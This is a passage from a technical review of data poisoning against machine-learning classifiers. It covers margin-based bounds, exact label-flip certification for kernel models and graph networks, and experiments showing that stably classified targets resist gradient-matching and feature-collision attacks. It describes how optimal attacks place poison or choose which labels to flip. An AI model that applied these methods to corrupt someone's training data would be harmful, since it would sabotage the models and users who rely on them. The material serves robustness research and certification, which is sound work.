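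Wide separation and a small spread reduce the first term, because most clean samples then have a large margin. The second term is determined by how much room there is for poisoned samples, and no clean sample's margin affects it.

The bound is loose. A tightened version for telling handwritten 1s from 7s allows an error of up to 20.1% with 3% poison, but the best attack reached only 3.6%. Suya and colleagues therefore also tested whether the three factors predict how well actual attacks work. They ran four strong attacks, each adding 3% poison, on linear support vector machines trained on Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish), MNIST (handwritten digits) and Enron (spam and non-spam emails), and recorded the largest increase in error.

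| Dataset | Error before poisoning | Increase from poisoning (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room for poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6 vs 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 vs 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Both ratios are high for the datasets that resisted and very low for Enron. Only the second reflects how much room the attacker has. Dogfish's classes are better separated, relative to their spread, than the digits 4 and 9, but the attacker has more room on Dogfish, which suffered slightly more damage.

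Suya and colleagues tested whether samples near the boundary make a dataset vulnerable to poisoning. They created Filtered Enron by removing the 3% of Enron emails closest to the clean model's boundary. The clean error fell from 2.9% to 0.2%, as expected, but poisoning then added 33.1 percentage points instead of 31.9. The final error was 33.3%, almost as high as the 34.8% on the unfiltered dataset.

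The filter failed because it changed neither ratio. The class averages were still only 1.18 standard deviations apart, and the attacker could still place poison across a range about 100 times as wide as the gap between them. With a range that wide, a few extreme samples can move the boundary through the main body of the data, so a thin empty strip beside the old boundary makes little difference.

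On Adult, by contrast, the clean model puts more than a fifth of the people on the wrong side of the boundary before any attack, but poisoning added only 3.2 points to the error rate.

Limited room for poison explains Adult's resistance more dependably than wide separation relative to spread does. Suya and colleagues computed the ratios in the table only on test samples that the clean model classifies correctly, reasoning that poisoning can add errors only there. On all test samples, Adult's ratio of separation to spread drops from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15. The other ratio drops only to 0.18, still far above Enron's 0.01.

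A resistant dataset can still contain vulnerable groups. In Adult, 281 poison samples, only 1.8% of the 15,682 training samples, were enough to attack the divorced craft and repair workers.

Suya and colleagues also changed the factors deliberately, because a correlation across six datasets cannot establish a cause. For the digits 1 and 7, they let the attacker use pixel values up to ten times the normal maximum. Such images are invalid, but allowing them does not change the clean data, the clean model or any clean sample's distance to the boundary. As the limit increased, the damage from 3% poison rose steadily from 2.4 to 15.6 points, and distance to the boundary cannot explain any of this rise.

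In another experiment, they replaced the 30% of samples farthest from the boundary with copies of the nearest samples. The clean error stayed at about 1%, but the damage rose from 2.4 to 8.1 points. The distances of the clean data did matter here, but the change also reduced the separation relative to the room for poison, so the two effects are hard to tell apart.

Suya and colleagues worked out the exact best attack for a single feature and two bell-shaped classes of equal size. It puts all the poison at the two ends of the allowed range, with the wrong labels. Wider separation between the classes reduces the damage if the poison is too weak to reverse the classifier, but increases it if the poison is strong enough to make the classifier swap the classes. With class averages four standard deviations apart, a swap would raise the error from about 2% to about 98%.

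### Resistance of a single target

The same idea applies to a single test sample, although its exact resistance is hard to compute. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can only flip training labels. They define robustness as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the test sample the class the attacker wants. This equals the smallest number of original training labels that a linear classifier must get wrong to give the test sample that class, so it measures collateral damage in errors instead of loss.

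In a set of 1,404 handwritten 0s and 4s, flipping two labels was enough for a linear classifier to fit every training label and still classify a particular 0 as a 4. But training might not produce that classifier. When Gupta and colleagues retrained on this dataset with the flips they had found for each target, the model gave the target the desired class in only 17% of cases.

They also prove that deciding whether a target's robustness is below a given number is NP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to many famous problems that have no known fast solution. The proof starts from one of these problems, vertex cover, which is to pick as few nodes in a network as possible so that every link has a picked node on at least one end.

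1. Each node becomes a training sample with label −1 and a single feature of its own.
2. Each link becomes a training sample with label +1. It has the features of both its nodes and one extra feature that all links share.
3. The target has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it to get the label −1. The extra feature must then have a negative weight.
4. A link can keep its label +1 only if at least one of its nodes has a positive weight, so the attacker must have flipped that node's label. Flipping the link's own label instead never saves anything.

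The attack with the fewest flips therefore flips the labels of a smallest vertex cover, which in a triangle is two of the three nodes. The argument works for boundaries through the origin. The published proof also allows a constant term, which breaks the argument because a classifier can then fit every label and the target without any flips. Adding enough all-zero samples with label +1 repairs the proof.

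NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and some versions of the problem are easy. In a support vector machine, a setting usually called $C$ caps each training sample's influence. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) shows that when $C$ is small enough, the target's score is a plain sum of contributions from the training samples. Flipping a label reverses the sign of that sample's contribution. The best attack therefore flips labels in order of how much their samples support the current prediction, largest first, until the sum changes sign.

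Even in linear models, the output margin alone doesn't determine resistance. Suppose two targets both have a score of 10. One score is the sum of 100 contributions of 0.1, so each flip lowers it by 0.2 and the attacker needs 51 flips. The other is the sum of five contributions of 2, so each flip lowers it by 4 and the attacker needs only three. The first target is 17 times as resistant because its score is spread across more samples.

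For the general problem, Gupta and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds instead of the exact number of flips. On a census dataset with 80,136 training samples, the lower bound was zero for 85% of the test samples but above 500 flips for 5%. The upper bounds averaged 2,542 flips, with a standard deviation of 1,685. These figures suggest large differences between targets, but a lower bound of zero is uninformative, so some of the spread may come from the method.

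On other datasets the upper bounds barely vary. For one set of film reviews they averaged 1,758 flips out of 6,920 labels, with a standard deviation of 24. This is probably because the definition also counts every training sample that a linear classifier would get wrong without any attack. In noisy data, these errors can make up most of the total. The number of extra flips needed for a particular target would be more informative. Gupta and colleagues do not compare their bounds with the targets' distances from the boundary.

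*Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2019) comes close to making that comparison. Its software lists each training sample's estimated distance from the boundary next to the number of poison samples that two attack algorithms need to change its predicted class. The paper does not report whether the two measures are related. In an example with 400 handwritten 6s and 8s, the target that needed the most poison under one of the attacks still needed an amount equal to only 3.5% of the dataset. An expert who examined the case suggested that the target was vulnerable because few other samples lay between it and the opposite class.

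The most direct evidence on single targets comes from experiments that remove training samples instead of adding poison. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, trained logistic regression models on five text classification tasks and searched for the smallest set of training samples whose removal would change a given prediction. The size of this set correlated with the model's confidence, which in logistic regression ranks samples by their distance to the boundary. But many predictions with moderate or high confidence would change if relatively few samples were removed.

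In one case, the model wrongly classified a positive film review as negative, and removing a single negative training review with similar words (both mentioned sex and drugs) would have corrected it. Flipping a label usually has a stronger effect than removing the sample, because the relabeled sample also pulls the model in the opposite direction. An attacker who can relabel data would therefore often need fewer samples than one who can only remove it.

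## How much of the linear picture carries over to deep networks?

The arguments about linear models apply to samples with fixed features, where poison can only move the decision boundary. A deep network computes its own features, so how far the linear results apply depends on how much those features change while the network trains on poisoned data. The features do not change if training adjusts only the last layer, stay nearly fixed in extremely wide networks, and can change a great deal in ordinary networks.

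### Frozen features with a linear last layer

Developers often take a network someone else trained on a large dataset, freeze all but its last layer, and train that layer on their own data. The last layer is a linear classifier whose inputs are the features produced by the frozen layers, so the linear results hold once we measure everything in feature space. Talwar's theorem, for example, applies if the features of the clean samples have a margin and dense pancakes.

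The last layer of a deep network receives only the features, so distance in pixels no longer matters. Two photographs of the same plane, one shifted sideways by ten pixels, can differ in nearly every pixel and still have almost the same features. If a photograph of a frog is altered to have nearly the same features as a particular plane, it is, for the purpose of training the last layer, a copy of that plane with the wrong label.

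A wide margin in feature space may still give little protection, because the last layer can be very flexible. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network to tell dogs from fish, it had enough weights to fit any poison image without misclassifying a clean one. The clean images therefore did not keep the boundary from moving, and one poison image was enough for each target, regardless of its distance from the boundary.

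### Very wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

A network can also have fixed features while all its layers train. Consider one small training step on a sample $x_i$. The step changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the output at $x_i$. The list of these effects is the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The output at another input $t$ changes too, by an amount proportional to the inner product of the gradients at $t$ and $x_i$. The neural tangent kernel is the average of this inner product over random starting weights:

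$$Q(t, x_i) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\nabla_\theta f(t) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_i)\right]$$

Training on $x_i$ changes the prediction on $t$ a lot if the kernel value is large and not at all if it is zero.

In a network of ordinary width, the gradients change as the weights do, so the kernel changes during training. The wider the layers are, the less each weight has to change, and at infinite width the kernel stays constant. The network then behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients at the start of training. With a penalty on large weights, that model is kernel regression if the loss is squared error and a support vector machine if it is the hinge loss.

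### Counting the flips

For kernel regression, one can work out exactly how many label flips a prediction withstands. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the output at a target $t$ is a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$f(t) = \sum_i y_i\, c_i, \qquad c = (K + \lambda I)^{-1} k_t$$

Here $K$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of training samples, $k_t$ contains the kernel values between the target and each training sample, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The formula for the weights $c_i$ contains no labels, so an attacker who can only flip labels cannot change them. The best attack is therefore the same as for a support vector machine with a small $C$. The attacker flips the labels of the training samples in order of their contributions $a_i = y_i c_i$, starting with the largest. If the output $S$ is positive, flipping label $i$ lowers it by $2a_i$, so the prediction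 changes once the flipped contributions add up to more than $S/2$. No other set of the same size has a larger sum, so no attack needs fewer flips.

Suppose two targets both have an output of 0.6, so the attacker must flip contributions worth more than 0.3 in total. The first target's output is the sum of 60 contributions of 0.01, so the attacker must flip 31 of them, since 30 would only produce a tie at zero. The second target's output is the sum of one contribution of 0.25, one of 0.10 and 25 of 0.01. Flipping the two largest is enough, since they total 0.35 and the output drops to −0.1.

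The output margin gives a guarantee if no single contribution is too large. A successful attack needs more than $S/(2a_{\max})$ flips, where $a_{\max}$ is the largest contribution. That means more than 30 flips for one target and more than 1.2 for the other, and the bound is exact in both cases. If the largest contribution stays the same, doubling the margin doubles the guarantee.

The penalty $\lambda$ determines whether the margin also reflects the number of supporting samples. Suppose a target is identical to $m$ training images with the same label and unrelated to all the others. If the kernel value between identical images is 1, each copy gets a weight of $1/(m+\lambda)$, and the output is $m/(m+\lambda)$.

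| Copies of the target in the training set | Output with $\lambda = 0.01$ | Output with $\lambda = 100$ | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.999 | 0.099 | 6 |
| 101 | 0.9999 | 0.502 | 51 |

With a weak penalty, the output is almost 1 whether one training image supports the prediction or a hundred do, so it is very little use for measuring resistance. With a strong penalty, the output grows with the number of copies and ranks the targets correctly. Real training sets rarely contain exact copies, but *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* describes kernel regression as a weighted vote among a target's neighbours, so the same reasoning applies to similar images. In that paper's experiments, networks trained with a weak penalty also seemed easy to change with a few label flips.

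### Exact results for single networks

The sorting rule does not hold in general for support vector machines, because their weights depend on the labels. Sorting would rank a training sample with zero weight among the least useful to flip, but flipping its label can raise its weight to the maximum allowed. An exact count has to include how retraining changes the weights for every possible set of flips.

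Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, do this with a method called LabelCert. They combine the conditions that the weights of a trained support vector machine must satisfy with the limit on the number of label flips. A solver then searches for the labels that minimize the target's score. If the lowest score still has the original sign, the prediction is safe. Otherwise, the solver has found a successful attack. The search is NP-hard, and LabelCert is practical only for a few hundred labelled samples.

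Sabanayagam and colleagues applied the method to graph neural networks, which classify each item in a network partly by the items it links to. One dataset contained scientific papers and their citations, with only 20 labelled papers in two classes. They measured the share of test papers that a model still classifies correctly after the worst possible flip of one label, chosen separately for each test paper. This share was 79% for the most robust architecture, 53% for another, and 23% for a plain neural network that ignores the citations. Four flips were enough to change any individual prediction in any of the models.

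These figures assume that the attacker targets a single test paper. Flips that change one prediction often don't affect another, so when the attacker had to choose one set of four flips for all the test papers at once, more than 40% of the predictions stayed the same in every graph network shown.

Links between items of the same class protect against poisoning in much the same way as dense pancakes. Sabanayagam and colleagues found that in artificial graphs, more links and a larger share of links within a class made predictions harder to change when the attacker could flip only a few labels. With many flips, the benefit could disappear. They also compared a common graph network with a version that leaves out its non-linear step. When the attacker could flip 15% of the labels on artificial graphs, 82% of the simpler model's predictions were safe, against 48% for the original. On the citation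 data, the gap was only about three percentage points, well within the variation between runs.

ScaLabelCert, the newer method in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, makes the sorting rule valid for support vector machines by restricting $C$, the cap on each sample's weight. The condition is that for every training sample $i$,

$$C \sum_j |Q(x_i, x_j)| \le 1$$

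If $C$ is small enough, no training sample can have a score above 1, whatever the labels are. As in Talwar's proof, every sample with a score below 1 has the maximum weight, so all the weights equal $C$ before and after any label flips. Such a small $C$ may reduce accuracy somewhat, although the models in the experiments remained competitive.

With more than two classes, relabelling a sample of the predicted class as the rival class reduces the gap between the two classes' scores by twice the sample's kernel value. Relabelling a sample of a third class as the rival reduces the gap by just the sample's kernel value. The attacker again starts with the samples that reduce the gap most.

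This shortcut makes exact counts possible for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The model was an infinitely wide network on top of frozen SimCLR features, which are learned without labels, so flipped labels could not affect them. Some test images kept their correct class no matter which 1,000 training labels (2%) the attacker flipped. The certified accuracies do not show whether these images had the largest output margins.

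On handwritten 1s and 7s, a single wide network trained with squared error still had close to 80% certified accuracy at a flip count where the best ensemble had none.

These counts are exact only at infinite width. For layers of width $w$, the network's output differs from that of the support vector machine by at most a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, with high probability. The factor $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$ is 0.092 for a width of 10,000 and 0.014 for a width of a million. The finite network and the infinite one could therefore make different predictions when the output is close to zero.

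The counts also cover only flipped labels. An attacker who alters the images changes the kernel values, which in kernel regression can change the weights of clean samples too.

### When the features change

In networks of ordinary width, the kernel changes during training, so contributions computed from the clean network may not hold for the poisoned one. Poison can move a target across the boundary by changing the target's features, as Shafahi and colleagues found when they retrained all the layers. A target with many clean neighbours in the original feature space may have different neighbours after training on the poison.

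Theory is less developed for deep networks, but there are some results on the kind of boundary that training tends towards. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on a linear classifier tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, even if the loss has no explicit margin term. They assume that some linear boundary classifies every training sample correctly, that the training steps are small enough, and that the loss falls off exponentially as a sample's score grows. The logistic loss, which is standard for two classes, has this property.

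The proof relies on how quickly well-classified samples lose their influence. With an exponential loss, a sample's pull on the weights is proportional to $e^{-5}$ if it has a score of 5 on the correct side, and to $e^{-10}$, about 150 times less, if its score is 10. The weights keep growing because larger scores always reduce the loss further. When the weights have doubled in length, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. In the end, only the samples closest to the boundary determine its direction, as in a support vector machine that allows no errors.

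The weights turn toward the widest-margin direction very slowly. After $t$ steps, the loss has fallen in proportion to $1/t$, but the gap between the weights' direction and the widest-margin one usually shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million makes the loss about a thousand times smaller but only halves the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the late stage as one in which the weights grow while their direction slowly turns. Other training methods can lead to a different direction, and Soudry and colleagues point out that this happens with Adam, a popular method that adapts its step size for each weight.

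Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to many deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, and $L$ is then the number of layers. Since larger weights inflate the scores without moving the boundary, Lyu and Li divide by the size of the weights to get the normalised margin:

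$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_n\, y_n f(x_n)}{\|\theta\|^L}$$

The proof for deep networks assumes a loss with an exponential tail and a network that has already reached 100% training accuracy. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. The direction of the weights tends towards points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but these points may not maximise it. For ReLU networks, the proof also assumes infinitely small training steps.

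In one experiment on handwritten digits, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs and still rising slowly. With a step size that increased as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs.

### Why a maximum margin does not mean maximum resistance

The normalised margin is the smallest value over the whole training set, so it gives no direct information about a particular test image. Maximising it also does not make all points equally resistant. In the example based on Long and Servedio's construction, the clean boundary already had the widest possible margin and was equally far from both groups, yet one group was more than 400 times as resistant as the other.

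Poison is also like any other training data in the theory. If the network can fit the poisoned training set perfectly, training tends towards a wide margin around the poison too. Suppose the data lie on a line, with the leftmost blue sample at 1 and the rightmost red sample at −1. The widest-margin boundary is then at 0. An attacker adds one sample at 0.8, labelled red. The classes are still separable, so the boundary moves to 0.9, halfway between the poison and the nearest blue sample. A blue target at 0.85, which was almost as far from the old boundary as the nearest blue training sample, is now classified as red.

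Having ten thousand blue samples at 1 instead of ten makes no difference in this example. Talwar's theorem depends on the protection that many clean neighbours provide, but that protection would disappear if training continued forever. Talwar limits the length of the weights, so training cannot keep increasing them until it fits every poison sample. Real training also stops long before it reaches the widest-margin boundary, when the number of clean neighbours can still matter. How much it matters may depend on how long training runs and how strongly it penalises large weights.

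### What real decision boundaries look like

A larger normalised margin could at least keep the training images farther from the boundary. For ReLU networks, a training sample's score, normalised in the same way and divided by a constant that limits how fast the output can change, is a lower bound on the sample's distance from the boundary in input space. Lyu and Li found that very long training noticeably increased these distances for both training and test images.

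Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, found the opposite in more ordinary training. Over 40 epochs, the average distance to the decision boundary for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images of clothes jumped after the first epoch and then declined, even while the test error was still falling.

The two results need not conflict. Lyu and Li's theorem concerns the smallest normalised margin and applies only once the network classifies every training image correctly. Mickisch and colleagues averaged the distances of all images, including those the network still misclassified. They estimated each distance with DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps towards it until the class changes. This gives an upper bound on the distance, so the true distances could have changed differently. Still, a network can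 become more accurate while its boundary moves closer to most images.

For a given network, images vary widely in their distance from the decision boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes and searched directly for the nearest point where the two class scores tie. One image was 0.178 from the boundary and another 2.14, or 12 times as far. Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images were on average much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Networks usually assign high confidence to both, so distance can help identify errors even when confidence is high.

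Measuring the distance to the boundary is difficult, however, because the boundaries are curved. Jiang and colleagues' formula would be exact only if the gap between two scores changed at a constant rate as the input moved. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network, it underestimated the distance by a factor of about two very close to the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some images farther away. Because the error varies between images, the formula could also rank them incorrectly by distance. Moving each image in the formula's direction until its class changed gave distances only 6% too long on average, though 7% of the images left the range of valid pixel values before reaching the boundary. The network used smooth activation functions, so the errors may differ in ReLU networks.

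The distance also depends heavily on direction. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, trained a network with ten hidden layers on 100-dimensional synthetic data in which only one direction separated the classes. The network's boundary lay almost entirely across that direction. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the separating direction, 12.4 when any move perpendicular to it was allowed, and 102 when moves were limited to three random perpendicular directions.

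The same is true of real images. On MNIST and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), a small change in coarse patterns of light and dark could change the predicted class, while a change in fine detail had to be much larger. On CIFAR-10, the sizes of the changes needed were more even. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped coarse and fine patterns in the training images, small changes in fine detail became enough to change the class on MNIST and ImageNet, so the data rather than the architecture must have determined how large a change was needed.

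These boundaries last only as long as the training data support them. In another experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the fine detail from all the CIFAR-10 training images and trained an existing network on them for a few more epochs. The network stopped reacting to fine detail, and the distances to the boundary in those directions became much larger. In a linear model, clean samples pull on the boundary and hold it in place. Features in the clean data had a similar effect here, and the boundary across them disappeared once they were removed.

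A small change in the data can also make a network switch from one feature to another. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built a dataset that a network could classify with a straight cut along a weak feature or with stripes along a strong one. They then gradually increased the weak feature's size. Below 0.2, the network used the stripes and almost ignored the weak feature. At about 0.5, it suddenly switched to the straight cut. Test accuracy was 100% before and after the switch, but the distances to the decision boundary along the two features were very different.

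This goes beyond the linear case, where poison can only tilt or shift a flat boundary. If poison makes a deep network rely on different features, a target's distance from the old boundary may have little to do with its distance from the new one. But the experiment moved every training sample slightly, whereas a poisoner usually controls only a small share of them.

In an experiment with fewer altered samples, the effect was much more local. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10, changed 100 of its 50,000 training images just enough to cross the boundary, and kept the correct labels. After further training, the boundary moved far away from these 100 images in the directions of the changes. It moved much less near 1,000 unaltered training images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

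Altering 0.2% of the training set therefore reshaped the boundary, but mainly near the altered images. The labels were correct and the alterations were not meant to cause misclassification, so the experiment does not show how many poison samples are needed to make a network misclassify a target. It does suggest that poison can shift a flexible network's boundary nearby with little effect elsewhere. Nearby clean samples may still resist this shift, but they are hard to identify from distances alone. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that the samples that support a deep network's boundary need not be the closest ones to it, unlike in a support vector machine.

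## Are stably classified samples harder to poison in experiments on deep networks?

Theory covers deep networks mainly when their features stay fixed, so only experiments can settle whether stable samples resist poisoning in ordinary networks. The main test comes from Xu and colleagues, who first presented it as *Not All Samples Are Equal* at a 2025 workshop. They argue that average success rates hide large differences between targets, and they proposed that the stability of a target's classification on clean data explains much of the variation they found among CIFAR-10 plane images.

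On CIFAR-10, there was a large gap between the most and the least stable targets in how hard they were to poison. The relationship between stability and resistance to poisoning was much weaker among randomly chosen targets, and it did not hold on a dataset with 200 classes.

### Counting correct predictions

Xu and colleagues measure stability by ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the share of correct predictions across epochs and clean training runs. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer image network) 100 times for 40 epochs each, which gives 4,000 predictions for every test image.

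EPA mixes several kinds of instability. An image that every run gets wrong for the first three epochs and right for the other 37 has an EPA of 92.5%. An image that each run gets wrong in three scattered epochs has the same EPA. An image that 92 or 93 of the 100 runs always get right and the rest always get wrong has about the same EPA. Xu and colleagues don't separate these cases, so a high EPA may partly mean that the network learns an image early.

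EPA also requires the true label, which a defender often lacks for new inputs. The substitute is the dominant prediction score (DPS), the share of the 4,000 predictions that went to the most common class, whether or not that class was correct. The most common prediction was the true class for 99.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images in the top 20% by DPS, but for only 46% of those in the bottom 20%. DPS therefore works as a substitute for EPA for the most stable images.

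### The 72,000 attacks

For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Xu and colleagues picked the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. They tried to get each image misclassified as each of the nine other classes and repeated every attempt with eight sets of random starting weights, making 72,000 attacks in total.

All of these attacks used gradient matching with a budget of 1%. Gradient matching makes small changes to training images so that training on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label. The target never appears in the training set. The network then trains from scratch on the poisoned data.

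In every class, attacks succeeded less often on high-EPA targets than on low-EPA ones. For planes, the success rates were 47.3% and 93.8%, respectively. Cats and dogs, which the clean network classifies correctly only 83% and 86% of the time, were generally easier to poison than other classes.

The most stable 5% of planes changed class much less often than the other group, but they still did so in nearly half of the attempts.

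Results for three car images show a problem with the comparison. The first image had an EPA of 99.9%, and 22% of the attacks on it succeeded. The second had an EPA of 68%, and 90% succeeded. The third had an EPA under 3%, and 99% succeeded, but the clean network almost never recognised it as a car, so the attacker did not have to move it out of the car region.

If the clean network already predicts the attacker's chosen class, an attack can count as successful even if the poison has no effect. Xu and colleagues found that this was true of 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and class they tested. They excluded these from a later comparison of wrong classes, but they do not mention excluding them from the main comparison.

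A rough calculation suggests that these automatic successes explain little of the gap. High-EPA images are almost never misclassified, so nearly all 1,135 combinations must involve low-EPA images, making up about a quarter of the 4,500 low-EPA combinations. If planes are typical, removing that quarter lowers the success rate on low-EPA planes only from 94% to about 92%.

But many of the remaining low-EPA images were probably also misclassified, though not as the class the attacker wanted. A better test of whether stability protects a correct prediction would use only targets that the clean network classifies correctly. Two of the paper's smaller experiments do this, at least approximately.

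### Stability against final confidence

In one of these experiments, Xu and colleagues tested whether the finished network's confidence works as well as EPA, since confidence takes much less computation. They attacked images of planes so that the network would classify them as birds, and compared high-EPA planes with planes that had a lower EPA but a final confidence above 98%.

| Planes | Average EPA | Average final confidence in "plane" | Attack success rate |
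|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 99.6% | 99.9% | 47% |
| Lower EPA | 92.5% | 99.99% | 91% |

The attack succeeded almost twice as often on the lower-EPA planes, although the finished network was, if anything, slightly more confident about them. This is the paper's best evidence that stability matters. The clean network classified both groups correctly with near certainty, so prior mistakes on the targets cannot explain the difference.

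Xu and colleagues' experiment shows only that a very high final confidence doesn't guarantee resistance to poisoning. It can't establish their broader conclusion that confidence does not predict how hard a target is to poison, because they required every target to have a confidence above 98%, which left almost no variation to compare. A plane classified with 60% confidence might still be easier to poison than one with 99%. Shafahi and colleagues' earlier experiment suggests this, since their attack succeeded more often on the planes with the lowest confidence than on random ones.

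Confidence is a limited measure because it saturates. The weights grow during training and inflate the scores, so a network ends up almost certain about images it learned in the first epoch and in the tenth. EPA includes information from earlier epochs and other runs, where these images still differ.

### Transfer learning

The other experiment used transfer learning. Xu and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and trained only a new last layer on 250 CIFAR-10 images per class. A 1% budget for these 2,500 training images is 25 poison images. They again took the 50 targets with the highest and lowest EPA, but only from images that all 100 clean runs classified correctly at the end of training.

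The experiments used two attacks. Feature collision, introduced by Shafahi and colleagues, gives a poison image nearly the same features as the target. Bullseye polytope uses several poison images and centers their features around the target's.

| Attack | Success on high-EPA targets | Success on low-EPA targets |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

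The gap between high-EPA and low-EPA targets is as wide as it was for planes in the main experiment, although the clean networks classified every target correctly. The attacks also shifted confidence less on stable targets, whether or not the predicted class changed. Bullseye polytope lowered average confidence in the true class by 50 percentage points for high-EPA targets and by 75 points for low-EPA targets.

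Feature collision did far worse here than in Shafahi and colleagues' experiment, where the last layer had enough weights to fit any poison image. A ResNet-18 passes only 512 features to its last layer, fewer than the 2,500 training images, so the clean images may have kept the boundary from moving.

These results are better evidence about confidence than about stability in the strict sense. In transfer learning, Xu and colleagues computed EPA from the network's confidence instead of its predictions, presumably because the predictions hardly vary when only one layer trains. A low EPA in this setting therefore means that the clean networks were, on average, unsure about the target during training.

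With frozen features, the clean network's final confidence also helped to predict resistance, as the linear theory would suggest. For feature collision, the clean network had given the attacker's class an average probability of 14% when the attack later succeeded and 1% when it failed. For bullseye polytope, the figures were 4% and 0.1%.

### Why is the correlation so weak on random targets?

Comparing the top 5% with the bottom 5% of a class makes a relationship look stronger than it is for most images. To see how well EPA works on ordinary targets, Xu and colleagues also selected 200 plane images at random and correlated each measure with the attack success rate. A correlation of −1 would mean that success falls in a straight line as stability rises, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship.

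| Attack | Correlation of EPA with success | Correlation of DPS with success |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | −0.144 | −0.095 |
| Bullseye polytope | −0.511 | −0.390 |

All four correlations have the expected sign, and Xu and colleagues take this as confirmation. But a straight-line fit on EPA accounts for 26% of the variation under bullseye polytope and only 2% under gradient matching (these shares are the squared correlations). For gradient matching, the evidence from random targets is barely distinguishable from noise. With 200 targets, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.144 about 4% of the time, and one at least as far as −0.095 about 18% of the time.

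That seems hard to reconcile with success rates of 47% and 94% for the two groups of planes under the same attack. One reason is that the success rates are noisy, since each combination of target and class gets only eight trials.

A bigger reason is probably that a straight line fits the relationship badly. The car with an EPA of 68% was almost as easy to poison as the one with 3%. The planes with an average EPA of 92.5% were about as easy to poison as the least stable planes, while those averaging 99.6% were much harder. This suggests that poisoning success stays near its maximum over most of the range of EPA and drops only for targets that the network almost never misclassifies. If the pattern holds, EPA can identify a small set of unusually resistant targets but does little to predict how hard the rest are to poison, at least under a strong attack with a 1% budget.

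Xu and colleagues recommend that anyone testing an attack report its success on the targets with the highest EPA, because an average over random targets makes the attack look stronger than it is in its worst case. They also advise defenders to give extra protection to the targets with the lowest EPA. That advice is less well supported, because many targets of moderate stability were almost as easy to poison.

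### Changing the budget

At a budget of 1%, gradient matching succeeds against most CIFAR-10 targets, so stability can make little difference to the success rate. Xu and colleagues therefore varied the budget in two sets of attacks, one on images of dogs, which are easy to poison at 1%, and the other on ten of the most stable and ten of the least stable CIFAR-10 targets.

| Targets | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.75% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
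|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, high EPA | 26% | 59% | 74% | 96% | 96% | – | – |
| Dogs, low EPA | 66% | 95% | 96% | 100% | 99% | – | – |
| Second set, high EPA | – | – | – | – | 64% | 78% | 73% |
| Second set, low EPA | 70% | 98% | 98% | 95% | 100% | – | – |

The results for dog images come closest to a direct measurement of resistance. With 50 poison images (0.1%), the attack succeeded in 66% of attempts against unstably classified dog images. To reach the same success rate against stably classified ones, it needed somewhere between 125 and 250 poison images, or 2.5 to 5 times as many.

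The difference is much bigger in the second set. Raising the budget from 1% to 5% (2,500 poison images) increased the success rate on stable targets only from 64% to 73%, while 50 images achieved 70% on unstable ones. Xu and colleagues infer that the difficulty of poisoning depends largely on the target and that a larger budget cannot fully overcome it.

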